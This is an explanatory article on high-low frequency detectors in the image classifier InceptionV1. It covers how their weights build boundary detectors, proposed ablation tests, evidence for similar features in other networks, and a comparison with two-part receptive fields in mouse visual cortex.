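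Schubert and colleagues describe the high-low input as one piece of evidence that an object has ended. Probability theory shows why adding such pieces makes sense. Suppose that one image patch in ten contains a vertical boundary, so the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that a frequency change is three times as common at boundaries as elsewhere, and a colour contrast four times. If the cues are otherwise independent, finding both changes the odds to

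1/9 × 3 × 4 = 4/3

Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into the kind of sum that a neuron computes:

−2.20 + 1.10 + 1.39 = 0.29

The −2.20 corresponds to the neuron's constant. With only one cue, the total stays negative and the ReLU outputs zero, but with both cues the neuron fires. These numbers are invented. Real cues are not independent, since a sharp bird and a blurred hedge often also differ in colour. A network that gave each cue its full weight would count some evidence twice.

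### Why polarity stops mattering

High-low frequency detectors of both polarities excite the boundary detector mixed3b 345, with similar weights. Schubert and colleagues found the same pattern in three other boundary detectors, mixed3b 376, 368 and 151. When they grouped the high-low detectors by boundary angle, regardless of polarity, the weights within each group were similar.

In the worked example of the previous section, a detector outputs 8 for a boundary of its own polarity and 0 for the reverse. Suppose that a vertical boundary neuron gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two opposite detectors:

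| Content of the image | Fine-left detector | Fine-right detector | Boundary neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine on the left, smooth on the right | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Smooth on the left, fine on the right | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Same texture on both sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The boundary neuron responds equally whichever side is sharp. In effect, the pair computes an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

This arrangement suits the task even if the object is always sharper than its background. A bird in focus has smooth background to the left of its left edge and to the right of its right edge, so the two edges have opposite polarities. A boundary neuron that responded to only one polarity would miss half the outline. The object can also be smoother than its background, as when the camera focuses on the background or a smooth cup stands in front of patterned wallpaper.

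InceptionV1 treats colour similarly. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah et al.) describes line detectors that are excited by colour contrasts across the line, whatever the hues.

A boundary neuron with similar weights from the high-low family can still respond differently to its two sides. Gorton describes mixed3b 376 as preferring fur on one side, so other inputs may distinguish the sides where the high-low weights do not.

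### Inhibition and continuous surfaces

A negative weight from a high-low detector lowers a later neuron's response when there is a boundary at that position and angle. Schubert and colleagues interpret this as a way to detect regions that must be continuous in some direction. Their example is mixed3b 314, a double boundary detector. Its strong positive weights coincide with a boundary at a particular angle, and its strong negative weights coincide with places where a boundary might have been but the object continues. As with mixed3b 345, the angle of the frequency change matters much more than its polarity.

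Consider an invented neuron for upright poles. It adds 4 for a vertical frequency boundary at each side of the pole and subtracts 4 for a horizontal one across the middle:

| Content of the image | Left side | Right side | Across the middle | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken pole, blurred background | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Pole whose texture changes halfway up | 4 | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| One vertical boundary | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
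| One horizontal boundary | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

The horizontal detectors inhibit the neuron when there is a break in the surface. On a continuous surface they are inactive, so they don't change the neuron's total input. The neuron would therefore miss a break between two parts with the same texture unless another cue, such as colour, also inhibited it. Similarly, colour contrasts perpendicular to the line inhibit the line detectors in InceptionV1.

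According to Schubert and colleagues, high-low frequency detectors help layers from mixed4a onwards detect more complex object shapes by signalling boundaries and continuity.

### Whether the connections matter on real photographs

The evidence for this account is almost entirely weights. A large weight has little effect on the boundary neuron's response to real photographs if the detector rarely fires. A detector that fires often may still be redundant if edges and colour contrasts already raise the boundary neuron's activation well above zero.

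Researchers usually settle such questions by ablation, switching off part of a network and measuring what changes. Schubert and colleagues don't report ablating the high-low neurons, and no later study appears to have removed them and measured the effect on boundary neurons or on classification. Konz and colleagues instead removed up to 10,000 of the training images that contributed most to the high-low concept. After retraining, their probes detected the concept as accurately as before. That result is about how a network learns the feature rather than what the feature does, and with only 20 validation images, the test could easily have missed a small change.

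The high-low circuit also lacks a test that the project applied to curves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built artificial curve neurons by hand and found that they approximated the real ones across a range of orientations and radii. Comparing hand-built versions of mixed3b 345 with and without its high-low inputs would show what those inputs can add.

Ablations of other neurons suggest how to design the missing experiment. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing a unit selective for beds lowered a network's overall accuracy on 365 kinds of place only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but badly damaged its recognition of places related to beds. Measuring only overall accuracy could therefore miss a real effect. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that removing two units together did more harm than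 the sum of the harm from removing each alone, presumably because one unit can partly compensate for the loss of another. It also found that a single episode of further training repaired most of the damage, even after the loss of up to 80 percent of a layer's filters.

The experiment should therefore remove all fifteen high-low neurons together, without retraining. Replacing each neuron's output with its average over many photographs would disturb later neurons less than setting it to zero, which could push them into an unnatural state. The researchers would need photographs with hand-drawn object outlines, sorted by whether the two sides differ in blur, texture, colour or only brightness. If the account is right, mixed3b 345 should lose most of its response at vertical boundaries where frequency changes but colour and brightness barely change, and it should lose little elsewhere. Removing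 fifteen other mixed3a neurons with similar activity would show whether the loss was specific to the high-low family.

The blur argument also needs a test in which researchers blur only the background of photographs that are sharp throughout. The blur should strengthen the boundary neurons' responses much more in the intact network than in one without the high-low neurons. Comparing accuracy for each category before and after removing the high-low neurons would then show whether those neurons affect classification.

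*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes a method for finding a sparse set of connections that approximately preserves one feature's responses. Applying it to mixed3b 345 would test whether that set includes the connections from the high-low detectors.

### Frequency and the perception of objects in humans

Experiments much older than the Circuits project show that human vision uses spatial frequency to separate objects from backgrounds. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) cite one of these experiments, by Klymenko and Weisstein (1986), when discussing mouse neurons that prefer frequency boundaries.

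Weisstein (1988), in *The Interaction of Sensory & Perceptual Variables*, describes how experimenters filled the competing regions of ambiguous pictures, including Rubin's image of a vase or two faces, with striped gratings. The grating frequencies ranged from 0.5 to 8 cycles per degree of visual angle, doubling at each step. The experimenters recorded how much of the time observers saw each region as the figure (the object in front) rather than the ground behind it.

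Observers mostly saw the higher-frequency region as the figure, and did so more of the time as the difference between the frequencies grew. Relative frequency mattered rather than absolute frequency, so the same grating could be figure or ground depending on its neighbour. In a follow-up experiment, Brown and Weisstein found that the higher-frequency regions appeared to be in front. They measured this impression of depth by cancelling it with an opposite difference between the images shown to the two eyes.

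This fits the blur account, since a viewer focused on an object sees it in finer detail than a distant background. It does not prove it, because a coarse grating differs from a blurred photograph and the experiments did not look for neurons like those in InceptionV1. The human effect also depends on polarity (which side has the finer detail), which the boundary detectors in mixed3b largely discard. Finding a boundary requires only a difference between its two sides, but deciding which side is the object requires polarity.

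The perception was also unstable, with observers sometimes seeing the higher-frequency region as the background. Weisstein found that differences between the two eyes' images gave unstable results with these displays too, and suggested that instability may be common whenever only one cue is involved.

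## Whether other networks and mouse brains have them

InceptionV1 might have high-low frequency detectors only because of some accident of its design or training. The alternative is universality, the hypothesis that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues explained in 2020 that if universality holds strongly, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features and recognize its entries in each new network. If it mostly fails, they would have to start again with every network, and could realistically study only a few important ones.

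Olah and colleagues also set a demanding standard of evidence. A correlation between neurons in two networks does not show that they detect the same thing, because a fur detector in one and a dog-body detector in the other would fire on many of the same photographs. Researchers would need to characterize the feature in each network and then show that the same pattern of weights builds it. Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal. For high-low frequency detectors, it consisted of examples from InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50.

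### Other convolutional networks

Schubert and colleagues looked for similar neurons in four other image classifiers: AlexNet, an older and much shallower network; InceptionV3 and InceptionV4, successors of InceptionV1; and ResNetV2-50, a 50-layer network with shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers. They then factorized those neurons' input weights, as they had for InceptionV1.

| Network | Layer with the detectors | Depth in the network | High- and low-frequency factors |
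|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% | Found |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% | Found |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% | Not reported |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% | Found |
| InceptionV3 | Conv2d_4a | Not reported | Found |

The detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 are individual neurons, not combinations of neurons chosen to imitate the ones in InceptionV1. The exact orientations differ a little between networks, but Schubert and colleagues report that each network's family covers all 360 degrees.

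Depth here means a layer's index divided by the number of layers. The detectors' depths range only from 29 to 33 percent, but AlexNet has just eight layers with weights, so moving its detectors by one layer would change their depth by about 12 percentage points. The absolute depths also differ widely, since AlexNet's detectors are in its second layer and ResNetV2-50's are more than ten layers in.

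The factors are better evidence than the depths. In AlexNet they are combinations of first-layer neurons, which receive the pixels directly. The first layer of a network trained on photographs consists largely of Gabor filters. Adding up the filters tuned to fine stripes at many angles would give a signal for fine texture at any angle. InceptionV1 has three layers to build the same signal. The two networks therefore seem to reach the same arrangement from different earlier features. Some of the other networks also lack the bottleneck that might have explained InceptionV1's clean factors.

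The comparison still falls short of the standard that Olah and colleagues set. Schubert and colleagues matched the neurons by how their feature visualizations look, and published no tuning curves or dataset examples for the other networks. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, one could look similar by chance. They also don't report how many detectors each network has, or whether they searched any network without success. The factorization returns two factors whatever the weights contain, so the evidence is what those factors respond to, which for the other networks is again judged from feature visualizations.

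Most of the networks also learned from the same photographs. The exception is a version of AlexNet trained to recognize places, in which Schubert and colleagues found three candidates, for down-up, left-right and up-down changes of frequency. They expect the detectors to form with most practical datasets, though they concede that one could invent a synthetic dataset where none form. But photographs of places still contain out-of-focus backgrounds and materials of different textures, so line drawings or medical scans would be a harder test.

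All of these networks are convolutional. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let every patch draw information from every other, would be a better test of whether the architecture matters, but there seems to be no published search for high-low frequency detectors in one. *Beyond Compression* (2026) gives some reason to expect a difference, citing earlier work that argues attention weakens high frequencies progressively with depth in these networks. The detectors could still form, because in convolutional networks they appear in the first third of the layers, before much weakening would have accumulated.

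### Looking for the same information in ResNet-18

Konz and colleagues trained probes on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNetV2-50, to distinguish photographs that strongly excite InceptionV1's detectors from an equal number of random ones. They used 362 images for training and 20 for validation. ResNet-18's training did not involve InceptionV1, so a successful probe shows that ResNet-18 carries similar information.

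The probes were most accurate in the middle layers, while a probe for photographs of snakes became steadily more accurate with depth. Konz and colleagues suggest that the later layers combine the frequency concept into features for particular categories, whereas "snake" is close to what the network has to output.

They consider this consistent with the Distill article, but the locations don't match well. Accuracy peaked in the third of ResNet-18's four stages, which ends about 70 percent of the way through the network, far beyond the article's 33 percent. A probe can combine many activations and pick up information long after the layer that first computes it, so the mismatch doesn't contradict the article, but the peak is a poor guide to where any detectors form. Probes restricted to a few activations did considerably worse. That would happen if the information is spread over a family of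 neurons with different orientations, but also if ResNet-18 had no dedicated neurons for the concept.

When Konz and colleagues removed the 10,000 most influential images, about 8 percent of the training set, the probes' accuracy held, though the validation set was too small to reveal a slight loss. They conclude that networks learn the concept from a wide range of images. This would help to explain why it recurs, since a concept learned from a few special photographs might not appear in a network trained on a different dataset.

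The probes may also have learned to recognize boundaries in general, since a photograph that strongly excites a high-low detector usually has a conspicuous boundary. To test this, Konz and colleagues trained new probes, described in an appendix, to distinguish the high-low photographs from photographs that most excited 57 boundary and curve detectors in mixed4b, a later layer of InceptionV1. These probes scored roughly 75 to 90 percent and did especially well in ResNet-18's second stage. The validation set again had only 20 images, and random guessing would get at least 15 right about 2 percent of the time.

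This result reduces the worry but doesn't remove it. ResNet-18's activations contain something that separates the two sets of photographs, but the original probes didn't need that information because they only had to tell high-low photographs from random ones. The two sets may also differ in other ways, since neurons in mixed4b respond to larger and more complex shapes than neurons in mixed3a.

### A prediction about brains

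A brain is a much better test of universality than another convolutional network, because it has a different architecture and learns differently. Olah and colleagues found it encouraging that brains have curve detectors, but thought it would be more exciting if artificial networks could predict a feature that biologists had not yet found. They wrote that a successful prediction "would be extremely strong evidence for the universality hypothesis", and that some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

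Six years later, Ding and colleagues published a study in *Nature Neuroscience* of neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Textbooks describe two main types of V1 neuron, both of which respond to edges between light and dark. Simple cells respond to an edge at one angle and position, while complex cells respond most strongly to one angle but tolerate changes in position.

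The researchers showed awake mice 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet, each for half a second. The neurons contained a protein that fluoresces when they are active, so a microscope could record thousands of them at once. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image. The median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, after adjusting for noise in the recordings.

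This model let them apply feature visualization to a living neuron. They first optimized one image to produce the strongest predicted response. They then produced 20 more images that differed as much as possible while each still achieved at least 85 percent of that response, by minimizing

L = (1/n) Σ_i max(0.85 − r_i/r_best, 0) − λ · min d(I_i, I_j)

Here n is the number of images, r_i is the predicted response to image I_i, r_best is the response to the best image, and d is the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images. The first term is zero once every image is exciting enough. The second favors sets of images whose most similar pair is further apart, and λ sets its weight. The diversity objective that Schubert and colleagues used on neuron 136 serves the same purpose. Comparing the images shows which features the neuron requires, because those stay constant while the features it tolerates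 vary.

The next day the researchers showed these images to the same mice. On average the varied images produced 75 percent of the response to the best image, fairly close to the 85 percent the model had predicted.

### The two-part receptive field

For many neurons, the varied images shared an unexpected structure. One part of the receptive field needed a fixed pattern. The other needed a certain texture but tolerated shifts in its position, as though each image contained a different cutting from one sheet of patterned cloth. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance, and describe it as

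image = m_V · T + m_F · B

where T is a random crop from an optimized texture, B is the neuron's single best image, and the masks m_V and m_F divide the receptive field between them.

To test this description, they generated new images from the formula and showed them to the mice. These images produced 86 percent of the response to the original varied images. Images from a simpler model, in which a shifting texture filled the whole receptive field, produced only 31 percent. Both parts contributed to the response. Masking the texture in the best image reduced the response to 33 percent, and masking the fixed pattern reduced it to 74 percent. Electrode recordings in six other mice showed similar structure, so the structure is not a by-product of the fluorescence method.

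The link with high-low frequency detectors comes from a further analysis of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons in six mice. About 77 percent preferred a higher spatial frequency in the shift-tolerant part than in the fixed part, and about 5 percent preferred the reverse. Simulated simple and complex cells showed hardly any such preference under the same procedure, so the method probably did not create it.

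Ding and colleagues then asked whether this division helps to find the edges of objects. They took photographs of birds with hand-drawn outlines and replaced the bird and its background with striped gratings. They made four sets of images of equal size. One set had a single grating throughout, and in the other three the two regions differed in frequency, orientation or both. For 99.1 percent of the neurons, the image with the highest predicted response contained a boundary, compared with about 75 percent expected by chance. Most simulated simple and complex cells responded most strongly to a single grating.

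In the images that most strongly activated each neuron, the two regions differed only in frequency for 39.2 percent of neurons, only in orientation for 21.6 percent, and in both for 38.3 percent. The shift-tolerant part aligned with the finer grating, whether that grating filled the bird or the background. This resembles InceptionV1's detectors, which respond to a change in frequency even where there is no object boundary.

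### How close the match is

In the University of Göttingen's press release *How mice see* (2026), co-author Alexander Ecker says that "the predicted best images are not fantasies of our AI model". That is right for the two-part images, which the researchers tested in living mice. But they ran the boundary tests only in the model. It had learned from natural photographs, so its predictions for gratings cut to the shape of a bird are less certain.

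The mouse neurons are also defined by their tolerance to shifts rather than by frequency. One part of the receptive field tolerates shifts and the other does not, and the frequency preference is an additional finding about most of them. In a high-low frequency detector, both sides seem to accept a general kind of texture. Ding and colleagues tried a similar model for the mouse neurons, with a shifting texture in each part. An earlier version of the study, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), reports that the resulting images achieved only 69 percent of the predicted response to images with one fixed part. The coarse side of a mouse neuron therefore needs a particular pattern, which the coarse side of an InceptionV1 detector probably does not.

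Frequency also explains little of the mouse neurons' behaviour on natural images. The researchers filled one part of the receptive field with random pieces of photographs and left the other unchanged. The median correlation between frequency and predicted response was −0.14 when they filled the fixed part and 0.09 when they filled the shift-tolerant part. The signs are as expected, but for a typical neuron these correlations account for only about 2 and 1 percent of the variation in response. The effect may have been weakened because the random pieces rarely contained the neuron's preferred pattern, but a neuron devoted to comparing frequencies should still show a stronger effect.

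The proportions differ too. High-low frequency detectors are a specialized family that makes up about 6 percent of mixed3a, while most of the sampled mouse neurons prefer finer texture on one side. This preference looks more like a general tendency of this part of the mouse brain than a separate type of cell.

The scale makes it doubtful that the classifier and the mouse brain have the feature for the same reason. In photographs, much of the feature's usefulness may come from the contrast between a sharp object and an out-of-focus background. But in the grating experiment, a "high" frequency meant one cycle per 6 to 16 degrees of the visual field, and a fist at arm's length covers about 10 degrees. Only very strong blur would remove detail that coarse, so the contrast between sharp and blurred areas is less likely to matter to these mouse neurons than differences between materials.

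No one has compared the circuits in InceptionV1 with those in the mouse brain. Ding and colleagues studied connections between mouse neurons, using a dataset that combines recordings with a reconstruction of the wiring. They found that neurons tend to tolerate more variation than the neurons that send them signals. But they analyzed 19 sending neurons and did not look for separate groups of high- and low-frequency inputs like those in InceptionV1. They hope to learn from more complete wiring data how several inputs together produce the two-part structure.

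It is also debatable whether this was a successful prediction. The suggestion was published first, but the mouse experiments were not designed to test it. *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2022), an early conference abstract, presents the work as a study of which changes to a stimulus neurons tolerate. This reduced the risk of bias, since researchers who were not looking for high-low frequency detectors had less reason to see them in their data. However, nobody specified beforehand how similar a biological neuron would have to be to count as one.

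Ding and colleagues draw the connection with the Distill neurons by analogy in their discussion, where they write that the two "closely parallel" each other. In 2020, Olah and colleagues thanked Sophia Sanborn for exploring links between their work and neuroscience, and she is a co-author of the 2025 and 2026 versions of the mouse study. The comparison was therefore not made independently by outsiders, though this doesn't affect the recordings.

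Claims about the match have varied in strength. Konz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the mouse study had "arguably" discovered an analogous concept in biological neurons. The abstract of the 2025 version suggested that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The discussion in the 2026 article says only that the feature may be common to both, and the abstract no longer includes the sentence about universal representations.

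The mouse results support a broad form of universality, in which different visual systems use differences in spatial frequency to find boundaries. They do not show that mice have the same feature as InceptionV1, let alone the same circuit. Researchers could fairly easily begin a direct comparison by applying the mouse procedure to InceptionV1's fifteen detectors, which would require no animals. If a model with one fixed part described those detectors better than a model with two shifting textures, the resemblance would be much closer than it now appears. Other species also matter, and Ding and colleagues note that V1 in monkeys and other primates is organized differently in important ways.
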